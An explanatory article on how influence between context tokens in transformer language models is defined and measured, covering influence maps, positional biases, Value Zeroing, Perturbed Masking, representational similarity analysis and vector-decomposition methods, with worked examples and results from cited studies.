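# Which context tokens most influence other tokens' representations in transformer language models, and how that influence is measured

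## What it means for one token to influence another

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually to the next token (a word or part of a word) given everything before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates these vectors in many successive steps before it makes a prediction. Some steps use only a token's own vector, while others bring in information from the rest of the text. In the sentence *Maria said she slept*, these steps can add information about Maria to the vector for "she". One token influences another to the extent that the second token's vector would have been different without the first.

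A transformer predicts much worse without this exchange. In an experiment in *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026), removing new influence between units from a pretrained transformer, while keeping the computation inside each unit, raised the model's perplexity from 38.7 to 1,315. Higher perplexity means worse prediction, and a model that guessed evenly among 1,315 possible continuations would score 1,315.

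### Tokens, layers and the residual connection

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. If each word of *Maria said she slept* is one token, the model starts with four embeddings and passes them through a stack of layers.

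Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Each step computes an update and adds it to the token's existing vector instead of replacing that vector (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The residual connection carries the existing vector forward to the addition. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the result as a running sum, in which a token's vector after any layer equals its embedding plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. This vector is the token's representation, or hidden state, after that layer.

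The running sum matters for measurement because it always includes a large contribution from the token itself. Influence from other tokens is added to that contribution, and the same addition can change a short vector proportionally much more than a long one. Models also rescale vectors inside every layer (layer normalization), so the effect of one addition depends on the size of the others.

### How material moves between positions

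Only the attention step moves anything from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads that work side by side. From each token's representation, a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. To update a target token t, the head compares t's query with the key of every token s that t can read, and turns the results into attention weights:

a(t, s) = exp(q(t)·k(s) / √d) ÷ Σ exp(q(t)·k(u) / √d), with the sum running over every readable token u

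Here q(t)·k(s) is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), and d is the length of the key. This operation, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions and passes the sum through a matrix W, the output projection, which restores it to full length:

update at t = [ a(t, 1) v(1) + a(t, 2) v(2) + … ] W

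A head at "she" might put a weight of 0.7 on "Maria", 0.1 on "said" and 0.2 on "she" itself. The sum would then include 0.7 times Maria's value vector. How much that changes the representation at "she" also depends on the value vector itself and on W. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head attends to is separate from what it copies from them, so a high weight on a token with a very short value vector changes almost nothing.

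The feed-forward step processes each position separately, applying a matrix, a non-linear function and a second matrix. It cannot bring in information from other tokens, but it can amplify or cancel what attention has just brought in. For this reason, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which measures influence in BERT and similar models, compares representations at the end of the whole layer rather than after the attention step. Context mixing is the paper's term for the entry of information from other tokens into a token's representation.

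### Reading both ways, or only leftwards

The tokens a head can attend to depend on the model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced a Google model of the same name in which every token can attend to every other token, to its left and right. During training, they selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals. Without hiding tokens, two-way attention could have given the model indirect access to the word it had to predict.

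In OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight there exactly zero (*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When "Maria" comes before "she", "she" can draw on "Maria" in both BERT and GPT models, but "Maria" can draw on "she" only in BERT. In a GPT model, the representation of "Maria" stays the same whatever words follow.

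Much of the early work on measuring influence used BERT, whose base version has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, 768 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 30,000. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Sebastian Raschka writes that the largest open-weight models are still left-to-right transformers. They are bigger than BERT, and their layers are less uniform. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, 64 query heads per layer, 2,880 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 201,088. Every other layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens, and an extra term in each head's softmax allows the attention weights to add up to less than 1. Some newer models differ more from the standard transformer. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Qwen3.8-27B with 16 layers of gated attention and 48 of DeltaNet. DeltaNet is a kind of linear attention that updates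 a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one.

Influence is well defined even in models without attention weights, because it depends only on how the target changes when the source changes. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) computed influence scores even for Mamba and RWKV-4, two types of language model that have no attention mechanism.

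### The influence map

I(t, s) denotes the influence of source token s on target token t at a given layer. An influence map is the table of all these values for one text, with one row per target and one column per source. The map below uses invented numbers for *Maria said she slept* in a left-to-right model.

| Target ↓ Source → | Maria | said | she | slept | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
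| Maria | (own) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| said | 0.10 | (own) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| she | 0.30 | 0.05 | (own) | 0 | 0.35 |
| slept | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | (own) | 0.35 |
| Column total | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | |

A column total sums one source token's influence on other tokens, so the tokens with the highest column totals influence others most. A row total sums the influence one target token receives from other tokens, so the tokens with the highest row totals are the most influenced by context. Both totals exclude the diagonal, which holds each token's influence on itself. On the diagonal, some methods include everything the residual connection preserves, while others include only what the token contributes to itself through attention.

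The causal mask produces the zeros in the upper right, which distort the column totals because earlier tokens have more tokens to influence. "Maria" has three later tokens, "said" has two, "she" has one and "slept" has none. Dividing each total by the number of later tokens gives 0.17 for "Maria", 0.05 for "said" and 0.20 for "she", so "she" now ranks above "Maria". The sum measures how much change a token caused in this text, while the average measures how strongly it acted on each token it could influence. The map can't show how strongly "slept" would influence other tokens, since nothing comes after it.

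The distortion is large in long texts. In *AhaKV*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined a common memory-saving method that discards the stored keys and values of tokens with low column totals of attention. On a 3,600-token text in Meta's LLaMA2, the totals fell steadily with position, and the method discarded a disproportionate share of the tokens beyond position 1,500. They also proved that the totals must fall on average if queries and keys are random. Under that assumption, row t gives each of its t tokens an expected weight of 1/t, so the expected column total of token s is 1/s + 1/(s+1) + … + 1/n. With n = 3,600, this is about 8.8 for the first token and 0.88 for the 1,500th, although neither token has special content. *ZipCache* (2024) compares the first and last tokens. The first token's total always exceeds 1, because it can read only itself and so gives itself a weight of 1,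 to which later tokens add. The last token's total is a single weight below 1.

Averaging over available targets does not fully remove the advantage of early tokens. In the same random example, the first token's average is still nearly six times that of the 1,500th, because each row sums to 1 and the early rows divide that total among fewer tokens. *AccKV* (2025) therefore reweights rows as well as columns, so that evenly spread attention gives every token the same total. Gu and colleagues add up only the most recent rows, which gives the earlier tokens equal numbers of terms but measures their effect only on the end of the text. Maiorca and colleagues divide each document into 50 stretches by relative position and subtract each stretch's average before comparing scores. This also removes any real advantage of position, including the very high attention that the first token often receives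 whatever its content (an attention sink), so the scores only compare a token with others at about the same point in a text.

Row totals also become misleading when each row is scaled so that its cells add up to 1. Many methods do this, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* does it to make different scoring methods comparable. The scaling preserves the relative sizes of cells within a row, but it removes differences in how much influence each token received in total, which row totals should measure. If the three non-empty rows of the example are scaled without the diagonal, "said" receives 1.00 from "Maria", and its row total equals that of "she", even though "she" received three and a half times as much from context. Scaling also changes the column totals. A weak influence on "said" now counts for more than a strong one on "she", and Maria's share of all influence rises from 63%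 to 71%.

In BERT, the total influence of other tokens on a token varies widely, and a map hides this variation if it omits the diagonal and scales each row to sum to 1. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of each attention step into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, then divides the length of the first part by the sum of the two lengths. Over 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT-base, this ratio averaged 18.8% and ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers. The ratio is similar to the row total but not identical, because contributions from two tokens that point in opposite directions cancel before the length is taken. It also excludes the feed-forward step.

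### Layer, input and output

A map of this form can answer three different questions, and papers do not always make clear which one they have in mind.

Within a single layer, the source is a token's representation as it enters the layer, and the target is a token's representation as it leaves. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* and *LIG* (2026) both produce a map of the influence between sources and targets for each layer. The plots in *LIG* separate each target token's own contribution from the contributions of other tokens. In its example, a sentence about a company's falling income, contributions in the first layer came mostly from neighbouring words, and around layer 4 more of them came from a distant phrase with a related meaning. In later layers, a source representation can already contain information from other tokens. By layer 5, the vector at "she" may hold a good deal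 of information from "Maria". If "slept" then receives that information through "she", the layer 5 map attributes the influence to "she" rather than "Maria".

To measure the influence of the name itself, one replaces "Maria" with another name before the first layer, runs the model again, and measures how far the representation of "slept" has moved after layer 5. This change includes both the influence that reached "slept" directly and the influence that passed through "said" or "she". This measure can disagree completely with one taken within a single layer. In the windowed layers of gpt-oss, a token 200 positions back has exactly zero influence within the layer, but it can still affect the target through the layers that attend to all earlier tokens, or through a token in between. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) counts these routes and shows that early tokens have many more of them to the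 end of a text than late tokens do.

A token can also influence what the model predicts. After the last layer, a left-to-right model multiplies the representation at the final position by a matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Jin and colleagues measured influence on the logits. They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models short lists of records such as "river: M", asked for the letter that belonged to one of the words, and replaced one token at a time with another of the same kind. They then measured how much each replacement changed the gap between the answer's logit and the logit of a letter that never appeared as a value in the list.

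A large change in a representation may not show up in such a test. Information that reaches "said" in the last layer doesn't affect the prediction of the word after "slept", because the model makes that prediction from the vector at "slept" alone. Even at "slept", a change that raises all the logits equally doesn't change the probabilities, while a much smaller change can alter which of two close candidates is more likely. The column totals that Maiorca and colleagues call marginal influence have the same limitation. Each total adds up a token's effect on the logits at its own and every later position, so the totals rank tokens by their effect on predictions. A token with a high total may have had little effect on its neighbours' representations.

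## Changing or silencing a token and comparing representations

The most direct way to measure influence is to change one token and see how far the vectors of the others move. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the text and store every token's representation at the layers of interest.
2. Change one source token, either in the text or inside the model.
3. Run the model again.
4. For each target token, compute the distance between its stored representation and its new one.
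5. Undo the change and go on to the next source token.

Each round fills one column of the influence map. The values depend on what replaces the source token, the distance measure, and the layer whose representations are compared.

### Ways to change the source token

Deleting the token is the most literal way to compare representations with and without it, and it works with any model. But deletion also moves every later token one position to the left, so part of the measured change may come from that shift rather than from the missing token.

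Masking a token keeps the other tokens' positions fixed. BERT has a special mask token that replaced about 12% of all tokens during training, so a text with one masked word resembles the training inputs. *DecompX* (2023), a method for tracing a prediction back to the input tokens, uses the mask token for this reason when testing which words matter. Left-to-right models usually have no such token.

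Replacing the token with another word works in both kinds of model and can leave a natural sentence, but the score measures the difference between two particular words. If "Anna" replaces "Maria", the vector at "she" may hardly change, since both are usually women's names. "Peter" might change it much more. Averaging over several replacements makes the result depend less on any one of them.

One can also leave the text unchanged and set the token's embedding to zero. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models' answers, does this while keeping the text length and attention mask unchanged. Zeroing any embedding is likely to disturb a model somewhat, so as a control, the study subtracts the average effect of zeroing 20 randomly drawn positions from the effect of zeroing the top-ranked token.

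All these changes alter the model's input, so the attention weights can change too. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, call this dynamic routing. In their alternative, fixed routing, the attention weights stay as they were in the original run, and changes in the output come mainly from the content of the altered tokens. The two methods can give different scores when a text contains two similar clues. Under dynamic routing, the model may attend more to one clue when the other is removed, so the removed clue gets a low score even if the model relied on it in the original run. Dynamic routing is better for predicting the model's output on a different text, and fixed routing is better for measuring what a token contributed in the original run.

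### Distances, layers and cost

Most of the work on representations uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the old vector u and the new vector v:

cosine distance = 1 − (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. It ignores length, so doubling a vector counts as no change. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates, also reflects changes in length, but it is harder to compare across layers because the same proportional change gives a larger distance in a layer with longer vectors.

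*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* repeated its main test on BERT with cosine distance, Euclidean distance and a distance based on the rank order of coordinates, and all three gave the same pattern. The researchers suggest this is because they compare each token with itself rather than with other tokens. A few very large coordinates can distort cosine distance, but rescaling the vectors to correct for this did not noticeably change the scores.

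Another option is to compare predictions instead of representations. One can take the change in the probability of a single word, or compare the whole distribution over the vocabulary. Huang and Chan do the latter with the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √ Σ (√p − √q)²

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the change. H is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no token has nonzero probability in both.

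Changing the input gives a map of influence for every layer at once, because the second run produces new representations at all of them. Excluding indirect influence through earlier layers requires making the change inside a single layer and comparing the representations at the end of that layer.

Changing each of n input tokens once takes n + 1 forward passes, one for the original text and one per changed token. Each pass also takes longer on a longer text, so the total work grows at least with the square of the length. In a left-to-right model, one can save about half of this work by reusing the stored results for positions before the changed token, which the change doesn't affect. Changes inside a layer require recomputing each layer n times, which adds up to about n full passes if one stores the input to every layer and reruns only the layer being tested. Testing tokens in combination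 soon becomes impractical, because a 20-token sentence has 190 pairs of tokens and more than a million subsets.

### Value Zeroing

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues proposed Value Zeroing, which silences a source token inside a single layer. In the weighted sum that updates target t, it sets v(s), the value vector of the source, to zero in every head and leaves everything else as it was. The layer then finishes its computation as usual and produces an alternative representation of the target. If h(t) is the target's original representation at the end of the layer and h₋ₛ(t) the alternative, the score is

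I(t, s) = 1 − cos( h₋ₛ(t), h(t) )

The researchers repeat this for every source to get the map for that layer, then scale each row to add up to 1. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) does the same when it applies Value Zeroing to sentences with several competing cues.

The queries, keys and attention weights stay unchanged because changing them would mix two effects. In the earlier example, a head at "she" put weights of 0.7 on "Maria", 0.1 on "said" and 0.2 on "she". If "Maria" were removed from the head's input, the softmax would raise the other two weights to 0.33 and 0.67. The vector at "she" would then change both because the content of "Maria" was missing and because the other two tokens counted more than three times as much. Setting the value vector of "Maria" to zero removes only that token's contribution and leaves the other weights at 0.1 and 0.2.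 The residual connection still carries the representation of "Maria" through the layer.

Value Zeroing compares representations at the end of the layer, so the comparison also covers both layer normalizations and the feed-forward step. The feed-forward step is non-linear, which makes its effect on a token's contribution hard to calculate from the attention weights and value vectors alone. Value Zeroing instead runs the step once with the contribution and once without it.

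The residual connection stays in place in both versions. In this, Value Zeroing deliberately differs from the ratio of Kobayashi and colleagues, which suggested that BERT's attention steps preserve a token's vector much more than they mix it with others. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that the residual connection dominates this ratio, although the vector it carries already contains context from earlier layers. The objection is fair if the goal is to measure all the context a representation holds. The ratio is still informative about how much context one layer adds, and a large residual vector also keeps Value Zeroing's raw scores small.

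### Tests of Value Zeroing

No one knows the true amount of influence between two tokens in a trained model, so the researchers tested the method in three indirect ways. All three used sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the verb must be "do" rather than "does" because "pictures" is plural. The researchers masked the verb and treated "pictures" as the cue, the one word that determines the right answer. They used 4,276 such items, half for training and half for testing, covering the agreement of verbs with subjects, determiners with nouns, and reflexive pronouns with the nouns they refer to. BERT chose the right word in 96% of cases before further training on the task (fine-tuning) and in 99% after it.

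The model could hardly predict the masked word without the cue, so a good score should show the cue influencing that word. The researchers measured the cue's share of the total score and its rank among all tokens. Value Zeroing did better on both than the other methods for measuring context mixing across all layers of BERT, and it also did best in RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two related models. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Multiplying them by the length of the value vectors (after the output projection) helped a good deal. Adding the residual connection and the first layer normalization to that calculation, but not the feed-forward step, made it look as if BERT barely used the cues.

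A later result makes this test less convincing. *NormXLogit* (2024) repeated it on RoBERTa with a score that multiplies the length of a token's input embedding by how strongly the token's own representation predicts a given word. This score identified the cues better than Value Zeroing in almost every layer, and a version that measured how strongly each token predicted the word "plural" did better still. Neither version measures whether information moved from the cue to the masked word, so a score can do well on the cue test without measuring influence between tokens.

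In the second test, the researchers trained a small classifier (a probe) to tell from the masked word's representation whether the cue was singular or plural. They measured how compactly the representation allowed them to encode the correct labels:

compression = N log₂ K / MDL

N is the number of examples, K is the number of possible labels (here 2), and MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the representations. Random guessing gives a compression of 1. In fine-tuned BERT, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and Value Zeroing also gave the cue more weight at those layers. Across all layers, the rank correlation between compression and the cue's share was 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after.

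The third test was for faithfulness, meaning whether the scores predict which tokens matter to the model's decision. The researchers blanked out one input token at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct word fell relative to the wrong one. They combined the scores from all layers using attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' maps together, and compared the tokens' ranking by combined score with their ranking by probability drop.

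| Method | Correlation with probe, before / after fine-tuning | Correlation with blanking out, before / after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Attention weights × vector length | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

The correlations with the probe were computed over only 12 layers, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 is not strong evidence. The comparison also has a conceptual problem, because a probe detects everything about the cue that has accumulated in a representation, while Value Zeroing measures what arrives in one layer. A layer that adds nothing can still pass on a representation that already contains a lot of information about the cue. Compression rose with depth, so any score that tends to rise with depth will correlate with it. Gradient-based scores,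 which fell with depth, had correlations between −0.77 and −1.00.

Value Zeroing had the highest correlation with the blanking test, but at 0.31 it was still weak. The researchers' own example was "The pictures of some hat were scaring Marcus", with the verb "were" masked. Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99, and Value Zeroing also ranked "pictures" as the main influence. Gradient methods tended to pick the nearer noun, "hat", which is singular and would take "was" instead.

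The combined scores did worse in later tests. *DecompX* evaluated them on two fine-tuned RoBERTa models, one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and one that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The test masks a growing share of the highest-scoring tokens and records how fast the model's confidence falls. Value Zeroing performed poorly on both tasks. *DecompX* acknowledges that the different set-up may explain part of this, but mainly faults the original blanking test for removing only one token at a time. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective may change little because the other remains, so both look unimportant.

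*NormXLogit* also found that the combined scores did not reflect the model's decisions on film reviews. It suggests that attention rollout may be partly responsible, and it also applies the objection about single tokens to Value Zeroing itself, with the example "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." This weakness is serious when explaining a prediction, but it should matter less within one layer, because an attention head adds up its contributions. If two tokens contribute the same vector, silencing one still removes half of their joint contribution, and only the later steps of the layer can hide the loss. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against using Value Zeroing with rollout to explain predictions than against using Value Zeroing to measure influence within a single layer.

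Value Zeroing did better in a test on translation models. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, used eight methods to compute attribution maps from two trained translation models, Marian-MT and mBART. They fed each map into the attention of a new, untrained model and measured how much it helped that model learn to translate into English from German, French or Arabic. Value Zeroing was among the best three methods when the maps came from Marian-MT, and the best in every comparison when they came from mBART. For French, it raised the BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation, on a scale up to 100) from 27.1 to 63.0, compared with 59.7 for attention weights.

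The researchers computed the maps using the correct translation, so the maps carried information about it, and these gains do not show how well the new model would translate unaided. The gains also correlated strongly with how easily another transformer could learn to reproduce a map's highest scores, so a map may have helped partly because its format suited a transformer. The study does show that the scores contain a lot of usable information about which source words correspond to which translated words.

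Value Zeroing depends on the structure of the transformer, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* warns that it does not easily apply to mathematically different designs. The paper also tested it only on models that read in both directions. Huang and Chan later compared it with other methods on two left-to-right models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but describe it as computationally heavy because it requires many forward passes.

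### Perturbed Masking

Three years before Value Zeroing, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, had built influence maps for BERT by masking words in the input. Their method masks the target as well as the source. To measure the influence of s on t, one first masks t alone and stores BERT's representation at that position. Then one masks both t and s and takes the representation at t again. The influence is the distance between the two:

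f(t, s) = d( H(x without t) at t, H(x without t and s) at t )

Here x is the sentence, H gives BERT's representations and d is the distance. Masking the target makes its representation draw on the other words. If the target stayed visible, its representation would consist largely of information about itself, and BERT could predict it without much help from the context. With the target masked, however, f measures how s affects BERT's prediction of a hidden word, which can differ from how s affects the representation of the visible word. For example, "Maria" can help to settle whom a visible "she" refers to, but when "she" is masked, "Maria" helps BERT work out that a pronoun might stand there.

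The method needs more runs than changing one token at a time. A sentence of 20 tokens takes 20 runs with one mask and 190 with two, because each two-mask run is used to measure influence in both directions between a pair of tokens. If the tokenizer has split a word, Wu and colleagues mask all its parts together. They average the influence on the parts to get the influence on the word, and use the first part's influence on other tokens as the whole word's influence. They extend the method to clauses and longer stretches of text by masking a whole stretch and averaging its representations.

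In their maps, words often strongly affected others in the same phrase. In a sentence ending "this will be a little different", the word "different" strongly affected the words before it, which is possible only in a model that reads in both directions. To test such patterns systematically, the researchers turned each map into a dependency tree, a diagram that links every word to the word it depends on grammatically. They then counted how many links matched those in trees drawn by linguists.

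| Method | Short newspaper sentences | Mixed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed Masking, Euclidean distance | 58.6% | 41.7% |
| Perturbed Masking, change in probability | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| Linking every word to the next one | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9% | 10.2% |

BERT with random weights scored low, which shows that the patterns come from training. Euclidean distance between representations worked better than the change in the probability of the hidden word, perhaps because a single probability discards most of what a vector of 768 numbers contains. But even with Euclidean distance, the method beat linking each word to the next by only 9.1 and 6.7 percentage points, and Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the relations it found were simple and local. On longer documents, where the task was to link clauses rather than words, it scored 34.4%, below the 41.5% scored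 by linking each clause to the previous one.

Some of the disagreement is a matter of convention. In "on Sunday", the main word tended to be "on" in the maps and "Sunday" in the linguists' trees, and some grammatical traditions also treat "on" as the main word. When the researchers ignored the direction of the links, the lead over the simple rule on the mixed sentences grew to 12.2 points. Trees from the maps also helped a separate model classify opinions about laptops and restaurants about as well as trees from a standard grammar program did. None of these results directly tests whether the maps measure influence correctly. BERT may combine words in ways that no grammar describes, and an accurate map would then differ from the linguists' trees.

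### Representational similarity analysis

An influence map shows that a target's representation changed, but not what information the change encodes. Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, addresses this by comparing patterns of similarity across many sentences. If the vector for "are" contains information about its subject, its vectors should be more similar when the subjects are "doctors" and "lawyers" than when they are "doctors" and "cars".

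Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, tested which context words BERT's representations encode most. They generated about 1,900 sentences of the form "The doctors by the cars are ugly", in which any noun could appear in either place, and took the representation of "is" or "are" from BERT's last layer. For comparison, they built three sets of vectors with known content from GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Each set joined the verb's GloVe vector to a noun's. The noun was the subject ("doctors") in the first set, the other noun ("cars") in the second, and a random noun absent from the sentence in the third.

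They then drew 200 sentences and computed how much BERT's vectors for the verb differed between the sentences in each of the 19,900 possible pairs. They did the same for each set of GloVe vectors and correlated each resulting list of differences with BERT's. A higher correlation means that the GloVe vectors arrange the sentences more like BERT's vectors do. They repeated this with 100 samples of sentences to check that the differences were consistent. They used Spearman's rank correlation throughout because the coordinates of both kinds of vector contain outliers, which would distort measures that assume a normal distribution.

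The correlation was 0.524 for the subject, 0.478 for the other noun and 0.440 for the random noun. In sentences with a relative clause, such as "The doctors that like the lawyers are happy", the correlations were 0.667, 0.651 and 0.600. Even the random noun has a high correlation because all three sets include the verb itself, so only the differences between the correlations reflect context. Both nouns in the sentence affected the verb's representation, and the subject affected it more even though the other noun was closer to the verb.

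Pronouns gave a similar result. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", "himself" refers to the politician, while "him" in the same place would refer to the person. In both cases, the noun that the pronoun referred to correlated more strongly than the other noun (0.717 against 0.696 for pronouns like "himself", and 0.726 against 0.715 for pronouns like "him"). The nouns' positions cannot explain the result, because the pronoun refers to the second noun in one construction and the first in the other.

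Lepori and McCoy also examined the marker that BERT places at the start of every text, whose vector often serves as a summary of the whole sentence. In sentences such as "The person moves a lamp", the correlation was 0.301 for the verb, 0.185 for the object and 0.113 for the subject. The verb had the highest correlation in all four sentence types they tried. They had no explanation for why the correlation was higher for the object than for the subject.

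Representational similarity analysis normally shows only an association, but this experiment comes close to an intervention because the researchers chose the nouns at random. A verb's representation could therefore reflect its subject only if BERT had moved information from the noun to the verb. The analysis still doesn't measure how much information moved, and a difference of 0.046 between two correlations can't be converted into a share of the vector. It also detects an influence only if the resulting similarities between sentences roughly match those in GloVe. It would miss a noun that shifted the verb's vector a long way in a direction unrelated to what GloVe encodes about nouns, though that noun would score high in Value Zeroing.

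Lepori and McCoy tried to answer the same questions with classifiers, as in the probing test of Value Zeroing. They trained each classifier to decide whether another word was the verb's subject, given the verb's vector and that word's GloVe vector. The classifiers did no better than always answering "no", which was right 83% of the time because only one in six words was the subject.

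## Splitting a representation into a share for each token

Silencing tokens one at a time requires recomputing a layer for each token. A single ordinary run contains much of the same information, because one can measure each vector before attention adds them up. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) needed about 5 seconds to compute all the maps of this kind that they tested on 256 film-review sentences, and about two hours to compute maps based on derivatives.

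### One vector per source

A head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by the output projection W. Multiplying each value vector by W first and adding afterwards gives the same result:

update at t = a(t, 1) f(1) + a(t, 2) f(2) + …, where f(s) = v(s) W

This step involves no approximation. For the attention weights of a given run, the update is exactly a sum of one vector per source. A layer adds the outputs of its heads, so the whole contribution of source s to target t is

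c(t, s) = Σ aₕ(t, s) fₕ(s), with the sum running over the heads h

Some models also add a constant vector after the projection, which belongs to no token.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed the length of this contribution, |c(t, s)|, as the score. In one of BERT's heads, the lengths of the f(s) vectors ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so tokens with equal attention weights could make contributions of very different lengths. Attention weights and vector lengths also tended to offset each other for some tokens, such as the marker that separates two passages. BERT gives this marker high attention weights, but its vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were higher (a rank correlation of −0.69), and its contributions were small. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

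Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the two scores with word alignments made by people. They trained a model to translate German into English and matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, the error rate against the human alignments was 25.0% with contribution lengths and 29.8% with attention weights. GIZA++, a word alignment program, had an error rate of 21.0%. Most layers aligned words poorly with either score. This is not necessarily a fault, since a layer may combine words for reasons other than translation.

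### A worked example

Suppose a target token C attends to A, B and itself with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, the vectors have two coordinates, and the layer has no normalization or feed-forward step. The transformed values f are (0.1, 0) for A, (2, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C, and the residual connection carries C's own vector, (0, 1). The output at C is then

0.6 (0.1, 0) + 0.3 (2, 0) + 0.1 (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0.66, 1.1)

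A contributes (0.06, 0) and B contributes (0.6, 0). Silencing A leaves (0.6, 1.1), and silencing B leaves (0.06, 1.1). The cosine distances in the last row are calculated from these remaining vectors.

| Score | A | B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Length of contribution | 0.06 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Cosine distance after silencing | 0.0008 | 0.116 | 137 |

Attention weights rank A first. The other two scores rank B first but disagree about the size of its lead. The reason is that cosine distance grows with the square of a small angle:

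1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2, with θ in radians

Silencing A turns C's vector by 2.4 degrees, and silencing B turns it by 27.8 degrees. For small changes, the angle is roughly proportional to the part of the contribution perpendicular to the output, and cosine distance is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. A contribution ten times as long therefore gives a cosine distance about a hundred times as large. The ratio of cosine distances here is even higher, mainly because removing B also shortens the vector, and the same sideways shift turns a shorter vector further.

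This matters for any map of cosine distances, including those from Value Zeroing. B's share of the two tokens' total score is 33% by attention weight, 91% by contribution length and 99% by cosine distance. The squaring also understates influence spread over many tokens. Ten tokens like A would together contribute as much as B, but their cosine distances would add up to less than 0.01, compared with 0.116 for B. Using the angle or the square root of the cosine distance brings the ratio of B's score to A's back to about 12.

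### Adding the residual connection and layer normalization

In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the split to everything up to the end of BERT's attention step. The residual connection is easy to include, since it adds the target's own vector to the target's own contribution. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight γ and adds a learned constant β. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the division applies equally to every part, so normalization also splits exactly:

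LN(y) = g(y₁) + g(y₂) + … + β, where g(yₛ) = γ (yₛ − mean(yₛ)) / sd(y)

Here yₛ is the part of y that came from source s. The formula divides each part by the standard deviation of the whole vector y, as the model did in that run. Removing the source would change the standard deviation slightly, but the split does not account for this.

From these parts, the researchers computed the ratio that averaged 18.8% in BERT-base:

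context-mixing ratio = |part from other tokens| ÷ ( |part from other tokens| + |own part| )

In the worked example, the other tokens contribute (0.66, 0) and C contributes (0, 1.1), so the ratio is 0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 1.1), or 37.5%. Simpler ways of estimating the ratio give higher values, both in this example and in two masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words.

| Basis of the estimate | Worked example | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
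|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 90% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Contribution lengths, attention only | 87% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, residual assumed to count for half | 45% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Contribution lengths with the actual residual | 37.5% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same after layer normalization | – | 18.8% | 16.2% |

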